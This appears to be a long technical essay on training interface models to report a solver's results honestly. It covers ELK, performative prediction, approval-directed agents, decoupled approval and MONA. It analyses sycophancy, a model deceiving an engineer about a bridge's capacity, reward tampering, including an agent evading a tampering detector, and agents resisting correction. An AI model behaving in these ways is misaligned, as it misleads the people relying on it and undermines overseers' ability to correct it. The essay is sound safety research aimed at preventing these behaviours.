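$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i^* \mid c_i), \qquad \nabla_\theta J_0 = \mathbb{E}_{c,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(c,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid c) \big].$$

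The approval gradient on the right contains the model's own answers, each weighted by its reward, so training reinforces a soothing answer if the model tries it and the rater likes it. The supervised gradient on the left contains only the targets, so a soothing answer has no effect on it unless somebody wrote one as a target.

Supervised training therefore copies a bias without amplifying it. If 30% of the targets for messages like the engineer's confirm his figure, the best-fitting model confirms it 30% of the time. In the earlier example, approval-based training raised the same 30% to 54% or 76%, depending on the pressure. A supervised model can still amplify a bias in use if the system always outputs its most probable answer, since a 60% majority among the targets then becomes 100% of the outputs.

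Nor can the model gain by steering within an answer. The log-likelihood of a target is a sum over its words,

$$\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid c) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t^* \mid c,\, y_{<t}^*),$$

and each word's score depends on the target's earlier words, whatever the model itself would have written there. An early word that would make the rest easier to predict earns nothing extra. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, describe a predictor as myopic if it makes each output the best prediction it can and does not use early outputs to make later ones easier. They treat this as an assumption about the model that training produces, and the objective alone does not guarantee it.

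Once the system is in use, people read its answers. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, argue that a supervised system will keep acting as if its answers had no effect on the target, even where they do. They acknowledge that the score is only notional by then, because the parameters no longer change and nothing rewards the model, but they claim that the training score still predicts how the model behaves.

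A model with no control incentive can still use what it knows about the engineer. It can have a response incentive on his confidence. To test for one, Everitt and colleagues first delete every dotted arrow that carries no useful information about the score beyond what the model already has. If the targets depend only on the solver's result, the words "I am sure" add no useful information, so their arrow is deleted. If the people who wrote the targets were gentler with confident engineers, the words do help predict the targets, and the best policy can be to soften the answer whenever those words appear, so the model can learn flattery even from fixed targets.

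### Where the pairs come from

A program can generate pairs by filling in a template from a formal statement such as "capacity 31, claimed 40", so the engineer's tone can't affect the target. For the inward direction, the program renders a formal problem as a sentence, then uses the sentence as the input and the formal problem as the target. People don't write like templates, so a developer can have a language model paraphrase the sentences for variety. This is fairly safe for inputs, provided that the meaning survives, because the formal target stays the same. Paraphrasing the outward targets is riskier because the paraphrasing model may soften bad news.

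Experts can also write the targets by hand. Their sentences will sound more natural and cover cases that no template foresaw, but they will carry the experts' manners and mistakes, including any softening of unwelcome results. (Whatever the pairs contain, the model may also have picked up habits from the internet text it trained on earlier.)

The remaining possibility is that a developer collects answers people liked and uses those as targets. Suppose that the developer samples drafts from the starting model $\pi_0$ and raters keep draft $y$ with probability $a(c,y)$. The targets then follow the distribution

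$$q(y \mid c) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid c)\, a(c,y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid c)\, a(c,y')}.$$

If $a$ is proportional to $e^{\kappa r}$, this is exactly the policy $\pi^*$ that maximises the approval objective. A model that fits these pairs perfectly learns the same policy that approval-based reinforcement learning would have produced, even though its training used only fixed targets.

For example, suppose that 30% of the drafts confirm the engineer's figure and the rest correct it, and that raters keep 80% of the drafts that confirm it and 40% of those that correct it. Then 46% of the targets confirm the figure. If the developer trains on these targets, samples new drafts and selects again, the odds of agreement double each round, so agreement reaches 63% after two rounds and 93% after five. In every round the targets are fixed and the model being trained has no control incentive. The pressure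 comes from the selection, which the diagram for supervised learning leaves out. Adding selection to the diagram creates a path from the earlier model's wording, through the raters' beliefs, to the next set of targets. A developer can't detect this by inspecting a finished pair, and so has to know how the pairs were produced before relying on the fixed-target argument.

### The diamond and the camera

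Even perfect pairs only determine how the model behaves on inputs like those in the pairs. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, bases the main objection on this limit. It describes a hypothetical vault that protects a diamond with so many sensors and actuators that its owner cannot operate it. A predictor takes the camera feed and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. A search procedure tries many sequences and picks one whose predicted video looks good to people.

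Some sequences look good because the diamond is safe, and others because they tamper with the camera or swap the diamond for a fake. The predictor presumably has to represent a theft somewhere in its computation to predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond afterward. To let the owner ask about the theft, the developers add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The reporter has the same job as an interface model that puts a solver's result into words. The developers train it on questions and answers from easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can tell exactly what happened.

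At least two very different reporters would fit those pairs. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks whether a person would call it "inside the vault" or "in the robber's bag". A human simulator takes only the predicted video and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. In the easy cases people are right, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same scores. If a thief puts a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

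Christiano and colleagues think it is unclear whether training would produce a direct translator or a human simulator. Predictable mistakes in the targets would favour the human simulator. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 yes-or-no targets are wrong in ways that a model of the labellers (the people who write the targets) can predict. A direct translator that assigns a probability of 0.99 to the true answer each time has a total log-likelihood of about −102, of which −92 comes from those 20 targets. A human simulator that assigns 0.99 to every target, including the wrong ones, has a total of about −10.

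One could try to separate the two with better pairs. For instance, a person could operate the vault while trying to fool the onlookers, then write the answers himself, since he knows which trick he used. A reporter that simulates an onlooker would get many of these pairs wrong. But a reporter that simulates someone checking for every trick a human could think of would get them right and still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. AI assistants could teach the labellers more physics, but the predictor may learn it from data far more easily than anyone could explain it to people. Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy as soon as they find one possible case that defeats it, so their objection shows that these strategies come with no guarantee, not that they usually fail.

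A similar gap could appear in the bridge example. Suppose the solver returns a long record of stresses along with the capacity, and the experts who write the targets look only at the capacity. That is enough for ordinary bridges, but for an unusual one, the record shows that a weld will crack within two winters under loads well below the stated capacity. A direct translator would mention the weld, but a human simulator would report a sound bridge, because an expert with the same file would have done so. If the solver returns a single number, the two can differ much less, so narrow translation may be safer in this respect, though only tests on real systems can settle that.

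### Shared error and pressure to please

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, an online essay about the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), argues that the human simulator works out answers for itself, much as people do, and fails where people fail. It does not aim to look good to anybody, so the essay considers it a misunderstanding to see it as a flatterer. The essay also considers "figure out the answer" simpler to learn than "predict what people think" when the training data is flawless, because predicting people takes the same reasoning plus an extra step. But reading the answer off the predictor may be more complicated than either.

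This matters for manipulation because a human simulator that overlooks the weld will overlook it for confident and worried engineers alike, whereas a flatterer would adjust its answer to what each hoped to hear. A developer could partly distinguish the two models by keeping the solver's file constant and changing the reader's stated opinion. Both could do equal harm, but the errors a human simulator shares with the experts do not grow as it gets better at judging what readers want to hear.

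The essay acknowledges that biased data would make a model more likely to learn to predict people. Pressure can also come from elsewhere in the system. In the vault example, the search procedure picks actions based on what the reporter will output about them. If the reporter is a human simulator, the search will favour actions that fool a human, even though nobody trained the reporter to please people. Similarly, if a designer had the solver propose a thousand bridges and chose the one with the most reassuring report, the selection would tend to favour bridges with flaws that experts overlook.

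### Hiding people from the model

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the ELK report, uses the term "instrumental policy" for a broader version of this failure. A model with this policy gives good answers only because they score well in training. It might, for example, predict what the labellers would write. Christiano worried in 2021 that such a policy might be easier to learn than honesty. A system that already predicts people can apply the same knowledge to its labellers. To answer honestly, it also needs to translate its own picture of the world into human concepts, which could be complicated.

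If knowledge of people makes the instrumental policy easy, a developer could try to withhold that knowledge. Christiano's *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* considers keeping the model ignorant of what humans are like, or of some details of its training, so that it cannot easily predict its labellers and answers honestly instead. Christiano thinks a model with no information about humans at all would have no model of humans to reuse.

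Christiano doubts that this can work in practice. Human artefacts reveal how people reason and which concepts come naturally to them, so some information will leak, and the model may end up somewhere between honesty and prediction. A model can also fail in the same way by predicting what the cameras will show and then working out what a person would infer from that. To do this it needs to know how people picture the world, which it can infer from the question-and-answer pairs. Christiano is also wary of any safety scheme that depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system. He prefers methods that would work even if the model understood people well, though he might return to hiding information if other approaches fail.

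His second reason applies directly to an interface model, because its training pairs are made of human language. To learn to talk to engineers, the model has to be shown how engineers talk.

### An impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalises the problem using causal influence diagrams. A model answers a question about a variable $Y$ after observing $o$. Its answer is truthful if it equals the actual value of $Y$, and honest if it is the model's best guess, meaning a value $y$ that maximises $P_A(Y = y \mid o)$, where $P_A$ represents the model's beliefs. A model is robustly capable if it has an optimal policy under every distribution, that is, under every change in how the variables of its environment behave. The developers can reward only what they can observe.

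The framework assumes that the model and the developers describe the world with the same variables, which sets aside the difficulty of translating between different concepts. It also assumes that the model is never mistaken about what it observes. The results that rely on the model having learned how its environment works hold for almost all diagrams with one decision and one utility, provided that the best policy depends on how the environment behaves and the answer affects nothing that the score depends on. This last condition excludes influence on the labeller. The evaluator who scores the answers gives an honest best guess based on a correct model of the world, an assumption that Friedl and colleagues call overly optimistic.

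The positive result applies to questions that the model's observations are enough to settle. Above some threshold of capability, the model's best guesses on these questions are always correct, so the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. More generally, if the evaluator is infallible, rewarding true answers also rewards honesty, because the model does best by giving its best guess, even when that guess is wrong.

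Fallible evaluators change this. Let $E$ be the answer that the evaluator believes correct. The evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, on some training distribution,

$$\arg\max_y P(E = y \mid o) \neq \arg\max_y P(Y = y \mid o),$$

which means that the best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from the best guess about the truth. An expert who writes down the wrong digit in one answer out of twenty, at random, makes no learnable mistake, because the likeliest verdict is still the true one. An expert who always ignores fatigue in welds does. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable model is dishonest. It is an evaluation simulator, their general term for a human simulator whose evaluator need not be human.

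The impossibility theorem covers the better case, in which the evaluator is never wrong on the training distributions, though it is wrong on some other distribution. The theorem assumes that the training objective rewards agreement with the evaluator's best guess. It also assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between models that are robustly capable on the training distributions, meaning that, for all the developers know, training could produce any of them. Under these conditions, the strategy may output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest model.

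The proof relies on the fact that "match the truth" and "match the evaluator" have the same optimal policies on the training distributions. A model that matches the evaluator everywhere is therefore optimal in training, and an indifferent strategy may produce it. The theorem depends heavily on this assumption of indifference and gives no probability for the bad outcome. It would not apply to a training process that tended to find direct translators, or to one that examined the model's internals as well as its answers. It also would not apply if the targets came from a mechanical source that was right on every possible input, because the evaluator would then never be wrong. Targets filled in from a solver's result come closest to this, provided the question is only what the solver returned.

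In this framework, the answer cannot affect the evaluator, so the dishonesty in these results comes from shared error, not from influencing anyone. That condition fails if a labeller reads the model's draft before writing the target, because the draft can then change what he believes and so affect the score.

### When answers shape later targets

The fixed-target argument fails if the target is produced after people have read the model's answer. Everitt and colleagues' 2019 comparison of safety frameworks gives the example of a system that predicts share prices for traders. It predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week, the traders believe it, the company goes bankrupt, and the system receives a perfect accuracy score. In this case, the answer affects the score by changing the state of the world, which creates a control incentive.

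Researchers call predictions that change what they predict "performative". Supervised learning normally assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, describes how deployment can undermine this assumption. People act on the predictions, their actions produce new data, and developers retrain the model on those data. An interface model could enter this loop without anyone intending it. For example, a firm might use its engineers' final reports as new training targets. An engineer who read "about 38 tonnes" may put 38 in his report, and the next model will learn 38 as the right answer.

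A prediction objective can reward more than accuracy in such a loop. Suppose that a model must predict whether the engineer will put up his 40-tonne sign. It gives this a probability $f$, he reads the forecast, and he then puts up the sign with probability $g(f)$. The expected log-likelihood is

$$S(f) = g(f)\log f + \big(1 - g(f)\big)\log\big(1 - f\big).$$

If the engineer follows the forecast, so that $g(f) = f$, every forecast is correct, but the score is about −0.69 for a forecast of 50%, −0.33 for 90% and −0.06 for 99%. A forecast of 1% scores as well as one of 99%. The objective therefore rewards making him predictable in either direction, regardless of the bridge's strength. Everitt and colleagues see a similar danger for the recommender system described earlier, which may get more clicks by provoking strong emotions if emotional users are easier to predict.

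Whether training optimises for this reward depends on how developers feed users' behaviour back into it. If they log what the engineer did and retrain on the log, $g$ is a fixed number during training. The best forecast is $f = g$, and once the model gives that forecast, training stops moving it. Errors such as the 38 tonnes can persist, but training doesn't reward the model for causing them. If developers instead run several versions of the model with real users and keep the most accurate, or use reinforcement learning on forecasts that people have read, the score includes the forecast's effect on the reader. In the example, the score's slope with respect to $f$ is $\log\frac{f}{1-f}$, which pushes any forecast above 50% towards 100% and any below 50% towards 0%.

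Testing on existing users may not reveal the problem. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses how well a model generalises when its predictions affect the people in the sample, the wider population or both. In the worst case it considers, people in the sample behave as predicted, which is misleading because the wider population responds in ways that make the predictions false. An interface model might look accurate among engineers who have learned to trust it but do badly with everyone else.

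In some cases no forecast can be right. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. If the forecast probability of many infections is above one half, the government imposes social distancing and there are few infections; otherwise it does nothing and there are many. The paper proposes asking instead for conditional forecasts of how many infections there would be with distancing and how many without. If the forecast affects infections only through the government's decision, it cannot change either answer. The solver's result for the bridge is already conditional, since it gives the load that would make the bridge fail. An interface model that learns to report this result has a steadier target than one that learns to predict what the engineer will do.

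A developer who does need predictions about people could use a counterfactual oracle, a system scored on what would happen if nobody read its answer. Everitt and colleagues show in their 2019 comparison that this removes the incentive to make its own predictions come true, because the actual state of the world no longer affects the score. The developer could approximate this by withholding a random share of answers and training only on those. But whenever an answer was withheld, the engineer would have to decide about his sign without the system's help.

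## The case for agents guided by approval of their actions

Fixed targets avoid the pressure to please raters by leaving them out of the objective. Paul Christiano's approval-directed agent keeps a person's judgment in the objective, taking the action that its overseer would rate highest on reflection. Because that rating is based on the overseer's judgment before the action has any effect, the agent gains nothing by changing the overseer's mind. This argument holds for the idealised agent, but ordinary training on ratings does not produce one. Even an agent that worked as described could exploit mistakes the overseer already makes.

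### Hugh and Arthur

Christiano's 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*, also on Arbital, describes a human overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. For each possible action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give if he considered the action at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A system that could assign probabilities to sentences could predict how Hugh would score each action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. Because Arthur works from predictions, Hugh doesn't have to rate anything, so one person can oversee many agents.

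The alternative is a goal-directed agent, which takes whatever action it expects to produce the best outcome by some fixed measure. Christiano expects approval-direction to "fail gracefully" by comparison. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur will behave half-heartedly, and somebody will soon notice. If a designer gives a goal-directed agent a slightly wrong goal, the agent has a reason to hide the mistake, because a correction would stop it from achieving that goal. He expects an approval-directed agent that misunderstands Hugh to be inert rather than malicious. Hugh can also guard against deeper misunderstandings by approving of the action "consult Hugh".

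This is less comforting for an interface model than for most agents. If Hugh rates answers superficially and likes a reassuring tone, he will get reassuring answers, which will please the person who ought to notice the problem. Christiano allows for an exception when Hugh deliberately approves of actions that conceal a mistake. In the bridge example, a mistake can be concealed without anyone intending it, just because the engineer prefers "about right".

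The agent's behaviour also depends on how Hugh uses the rating scale. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks there is a 1% chance that it will collapse, and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Christiano suggests that Hugh should reward driving only when Arthur knows the bridge is safe, give ratings that reflect how bad each outcome is, or preferably do both. If a safe crossing earns 1, waiting earns 0.9 and a collapse earns −1,000, the expected rating of driving falls to about −9 and Arthur waits. The overseer of an interface model would likewise have to mark down an answer that was more confident than the analysis justified, even if its figure turned out to be right.

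### A later rating or a present judgment

The case for approval-direction rests on when the judgment takes place. Let $V(h,a)$ be the rating that an overseer in state of mind $h$ gives to action $a$. Let $h_0$ be his state of mind before the agent acts, and $h_a$ his state of mind after action $a$. Two agents that both "maximise approval" can then choose differently:

$$a_{\text{later}} = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(h_a, a)\big], \qquad a_{\text{present}} = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(h_0, a)\big].$$

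An agent that maximizes a later rating can raise its score by changing $h_a$, but it cannot do this if its score comes from the present judgment, because $h_0$ is already fixed.

Suppose that the solver has returned 31 tonnes. The interface model could report the 31, or it could tell the engineer that the analysis confirms his 40 and invent a technical reason for it. If someone described both plans and the solver's result to him in advance, he might rate the honest plan 7 and the deceptive plan 1. If the deception worked, he would believe the 40 and might rate the answer 9, whereas the honest answer would disappoint him and get a 6. The agent that seeks the later rating therefore deceives him, and the agent that consults his present judgment reports the 31. In the second agent's causal diagram, no path runs from the wording through his belief after reading to the rating, so the agent has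 no control incentive on that belief.

The description of the plan has to include the solver's result. If the engineer didn't know about the 31 and was asked only whether "40 tonnes" was a good answer, he would say yes because he already believes it. Using his present judgment removes the reward for changing his mind but leaves the reward for agreeing with him. That is why Christiano's rule refers to what Hugh would conclude if he understood the situation and thought about it.

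Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) treats approval-direction as the second of two similar moves. A standard reinforcement learner predicts and tries to maximise its reward, so it has an incentive to hack the reward's source, which is known as wireheading. An "observation-utility agent" avoids this by judging plans with its current utility function, which gives a low score to a plan to rewrite that function. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading. The hard problem arises when the utility depends on how much a person likes the plan, since the agent can usually manipulate the person. Approval-direction attempts to solve the hard problem by replacing the utility function with the person's judgment.

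Everitt and Hutter analyse the easier move in detail, calling it current-RF (reward function) optimization. In their example, an agent earns +1 for each diamond in a goal area and −1 for each rock, but it can flip either sign by standing on a particular tile. A standard agent flips the sign for rocks and fills the area with rocks and diamonds. An agent that evaluates its plans with the current signs counts each rock as a loss, so flipping the sign gains it nothing. Evaluating plans this way requires query access, the ability to calculate the reward of a state without visiting it. Query access is easy to provide when the reward function is a computer program, and much harder when the reward comes from a person.

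Even with query access, an agent that plans several steps ahead can go wrong in two ways. If it expects its later actions to follow whatever reward function is in force at the time, it has an incentive to preserve the current one and may resist correction by its designers. If it plans as though the current function will always be in force, it loses that incentive but may start a process that nobody can stop. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a diamond-making process that keeps running after the user has all the diamonds he wants. Similarly, an agent that planned far ahead to satisfy its current overseer could have an incentive to keep him from learning anything that would change his mind. Christiano answers that the overseer controls this, since he can disapprove of any action that would change or freeze how the agent makes decisions.

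### Why ordinary training on ratings rewards tampering

In ordinary approval-based training, the rater scores a reply after reading it. The score therefore reflects any effect the reply has had on him, so training favours an agent that seeks the rating he gives after being influenced. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) shows that this happens even when the objective is myopic, meaning that it counts only the immediate score.

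They write $\delta(s,a)$ for the overseer's true approval of action $a$ in situation $s$. The action leads to a new situation $s'$, which may corrupt the feedback by adding an offset $c_{s'}$. An algorithm that treats the observed feedback as its reward, and ignores all later rewards, has the optimal policy

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \Big(\delta(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[c_{s'} \mid s, a\big]\Big).$$

The second term rewards tampering, and it outweighs the first if the offsets are large enough. Suppose the engineer's true approval is 6 for a plain answer and 5 for a flattering one, but flattery puts him in a good mood, which makes him add 3 points to whatever he rates next. The flattering answer gets 8 and the plain one 6, so training makes flattery more common. Ignoring later rewards doesn't help, because the answer improves his mood before he scores it.

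Uesato and colleagues first consider having the overseer score a description of each action before the agent carries it out. Since that would require a person at every step, they propose decoupled approval instead. The agent draws two actions independently from the same policy: $a$, which it takes, and a query $k$, which the overseer scores. Training then adjusts only the probability of the query:

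$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'}\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The offset depends on the action taken and so carries no information about the query. The average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$ over queries is zero, because probabilities must always sum to one. The offset therefore cancels on average, and the expected update is the same as it would have been with no corruption at all. If the interface model sends the flattering answer half the time, the engineer's good mood adds an average of 1.5 points to every query, whichever answer it concerns. The plain answer averages 7.5 and the flattering one 6.5, so the difference of one point in his true approval survives.

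The paper also analyzes Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action. It proves that, with a suitable correction for how often the agent queries each action, the differences between these estimates converge to the differences in true approval. An agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate therefore ends up choosing the actions the overseer approves of most.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The feedback it learns from is the distance between two blocks in the same world, so the agent can falsify the feedback by pushing the blocks. An episode counts as tampering if the observed feedback ever differs from the true feedback by more than a set threshold.

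| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Myopic approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Myopic approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, which the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

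The bottom row is the baseline, because that agent had nothing to gain from the blocks and still disturbed them in 6% of episodes. Myopic approval removed most of the tampering by itself. Agents trained this way never made a detour to reach the blocks, but they did use any they came across while collecting apples. This is a concern for an interface model, which can influence the rater in every answer it writes. The agent with the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

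These results come from one kind of game and are averaged over two training runs per method. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so it was more accurate and easier to obtain than human approval would be. People might also find decoupled feedback harder to give, since they have to judge actions whose effects they never see.

### A changed belief is harder to cancel than a good mood

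Decoupling cancels the corruption only if the corruption shifts every query's rating by the same amount. A good mood might raise all ratings roughly equally, but a false belief does not. If an answer convinces the engineer that his bridge carries 40 tonnes, he will give higher ratings specifically to answers that say 40. Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandizing if it raises the feedback for queries about that action, and they acknowledge that their assumption rules out many realistic cases of this kind.

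Suppose the engineer's true approval is 6 for the plain answer and 5 for the misleading one, which gives the figure as 40. Once he has read the misleading answer, he rates any queried answer of 40 four points higher and all others as before. If the model sends the misleading answer with probability $p$, that answer's average rating when queried is $5 + 4p$, while the plain answer's stays at 6. Training therefore makes the misleading answer rarer when $p$ is below one quarter and more common when $p$ is above it. In this example, decoupled approval would protect a model that seldom misled people to begin with, but would lead one that often did so to mislead them more. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their guarantees could survive if the agent chose self-aggrandizing actions rarely enough, as happens here when $p$ is below one quarter, but they leave a proof to future work.

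A developer could remove this effect by using a separate rater who never sees the model's answers to the engineer. But the query can still influence that rater. In the apple world, describing a push does not move a block, so an overseer can safely judge the agent's plan in advance. An interface model, however, acts by producing text, so anyone who reads a draft to score it has already been exposed to any influence it has. The rater needs something that the draft cannot alter, such as the solver's result on a separate screen.

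### Objections to the idealised agent

Even an agent that consults only the overseer's present judgment may find actions that the overseer rates too highly. Suppose the overseer would rate an honest answer 7, but one draft in a thousand is slanted cleverly enough to get a 9 even after hours of thought. An agent that considers enough drafts will find the slanted one. It doesn't need to change the overseer's mind, because it can exploit a flaw already present in the overseer's judgment. The problem gets worse as the agent becomes more capable, because it can search more widely.

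Christiano replies that the agent's internal decisions could be approval-directed too. Hugh would disapprove of a search for drafts that exploit his errors, so an agent that took only the steps of reasoning he approved of would never run that search. But Hugh can also misjudge steps of reasoning. He would also have to be able to follow them, which nobody can yet do reliably for a large neural network. Christiano thinks the most important open question is probably whether anyone can build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behaviour inside it. In his essay, he also doubted that one could find such an agent by searching over possible agents and testing only their behaviour. He later withdrew that conclusion and came to think that such a search, or gradient descent, could probably work.

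The search may also exploit a learned model of the overseer rather than the overseer. A capable agent considers far more plans than any person could read, so in practice it would consult such a model. Demski asks how anyone could trust this model, and describes a difficulty much like that of the human simulator. A system that learns from labelled examples what counts as building a bridge may instead learn "what these people labelled as bridge-building", which fits the labels at least as well. More negative examples cannot rule this out, because people would have to label the same example as both bridge-building and not bridge-building.

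A stand-in for the engineer could go wrong in the same way. It might learn which answers raters scored highly in the training data, even when they were tired or hurried, rather than which answers he would approve of on reflection. Demski suggests having people evaluate the system's hypotheses, for instance by classifying made-up cases set in worlds where nobody is labelling anything. That would require the system to explain its concepts in terms people understand, which is itself a hard problem.

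Christiano worries less about errors in the stand-in. He expects a flawed description of Hugh to fail harmlessly, since it is unlikely to describe another intelligence with its own plans. But he is least comfortable with the version in which Arthur learns Hugh's approval from examples, and would not use it when the stakes are high. In that version, Arthur predicts the rating Hugh will enter later, if he enters one at all, and the prediction depends partly on what Arthur does now. Christiano says Arthur would not try to manipulate these ratings. Still, this version is the closest to how developers train models today, and it comes close to blurring the distinction between a later rating and a present judgment.

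### How far the overseer's understanding limits the agent

Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so whichever is weaker limits the quality of Arthur's decisions. At chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good. An overseer who cannot spot the failing weld in the solver's record has no reason to prefer an answer that mentions it.

Christiano gives several reasons why this limit may be less strict than it looks. Arthur predicts what Hugh would say after long thought, with powerful computers, assistants and hindsight, but Hugh doesn't have to actually go through that process. Hugh can also judge small decisions, such as which chess variations to explore, and billions of well-judged small decisions may add up to play far better than his own. In later writing, Christiano adds that the overseer needs to know only what the agent knows, not everything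 relevant to the outcome. To judge an answer about the bridge, the overseer would need to understand the solver's file, but not to know whether the bridge will stand.

Demski also worries that an approval-directed agent may be unable to compete with agents that plan ahead. The overseer can supply the foresight by approving of actions that will have good results later, but *MONA* (2025) warns that approval based on observed outcomes can bring back the incentives of ordinary reinforcement learning, and calls the extreme case "recreating RL".

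Christiano answers more generally that most of these problems are more severe for goal-directed agents. A learned goal can also diverge from what people want, and a search for plans that score well under it will exploit the difference. Specifying the goal requires someone to evaluate whole futures, which is much harder than evaluating a single action. This is a good reason to prefer approval-direction to goal-direction if one of them is necessary. It is a weaker argument against training on translation pairs, where a designer can use the solver's result to set the training target and may not need an overseer's rating.

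Christiano proposed amplification to keep the overseer ahead of the agent. A person works with several copies of the current agent to make better judgments than either could alone, a new agent learns to reproduce those judgments, and the process repeats. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, rejects these methods, arguing in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) that a model cannot learn by imitation how to go on learning. If such a system did keep improving, the improvement would come from code that gathered data and retrained it, not from the imitation. He expects systems built by amplification to be too weak to play an important part in the dangers of superintelligent AI or in averting them. This objection matters less for an interface model, because the two-part design deliberately keeps that model comparatively weak.

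Byrnes still thinks approval-direction may be promising, because people sometimes behave this way. Someone who is proud of his honesty, and admires a friend who values honesty, would not want to win her approval by tricking her into thinking him honest. Even if he were certain that the trick would work and impress her, the plan would appal him, because he imagines what she would think of it now. Byrnes takes this as evidence that a judge's present view of a plan can guide an intelligent mind, but says he doesn't know whether this leads to a safe way of building one.

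## The case for objectives that stop at the next reply

An approval-directed agent relies on a judgment that its action cannot influence. A myopic objective is a simpler change to training, which stops counting the approval of later replies towards earlier ones. Flattery can still raise the score of the current reply, but the model no longer has an incentive to build trust or dependence now in order to win approval later.

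Suppose the engineer's conversation about his bridge runs to five replies. In the first, the interface model can either advise him to have an inspector confirm the grade of steel or assure him that he needs no inspection. He would rate the advice 6 and the assurance 5, because the assurance sounds a little glib. If he accepts the assurance and skips the inspection, nothing contradicts the model's four later answers, and he rates each of them 9. If he follows the advice, the inspector's findings complicate the later answers, and he rates each of them 6. Over the whole conversation, his ratings total 41 with the assurance and 30 with the advice.

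In policy-gradient training, the two objectives give each reply a different weight. With $G_t$ for the summed reward from step $t$ onwards and $R_t$ for the reward at step $t$ alone, as before, the two kinds of update are

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{conversation}} \propto \sum_t G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad \Delta\theta_{\text{myopic}} \propto \sum_t R_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

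The first update credits the assurance with 41 points and the advice with 30. The second credits the assurance with 5 and the advice with 6, so it favours the advice. The model still receives the later nines whenever it talks the engineer out of an inspection, but each nine reinforces only the reply that received it.

Merely discounting later rewards would not be enough here. The assurance still wins at any discount factor above about 0.25.

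### Foresight from the overseer

A purely myopic model also loses useful foresight. It might never ask which grade of steel the bridge has, because the engineer finds the question tiresome and the benefit comes only with the next answer. In January 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a method for restoring that foresight.

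In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best action in situation $s_i$ is

$$a_i = \arg\max_a \Big( r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big] \Big),$$

where the second term is the reward the agent can expect later. MONA replaces that term with an overseer's forecast:

$$a_i = \arg\max_a \Big( r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a) \Big).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$, the non-myopic approval, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. If the engineer rates a guess about the steel 6 and a question about it 4, the guess has the higher immediate reward. An overseer who knows that the answer depends on the steel's grade might add 3 for the question and nothing for the guess, which would bring the question to 7 and leave the guess at 6. The same overseer would add nothing for talking the engineer out of an inspection,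 because they would see no engineering value in it.

The overseer can be a person, a reward model, a hand-written rule or something as slow as a research project. The forecast must leave out the actual result of the agent's action, because otherwise later rewards re-enter the objective through $r^A$.

Farquhar and colleagues divide reward hacking into two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward. In multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy earns a high total, and at least two of its steps are each necessary for that total but not sufficient alone. MONA addresses only the multi-step kind. They make this precise by proving that an ordinary agent choosing action $a_i$ has a control incentive on the present state, the present reward, and every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has one only on the present state and on $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$.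 This follows from the causal influence diagram, in which no later reward contributes to the MONA agent's score for $a_i$.

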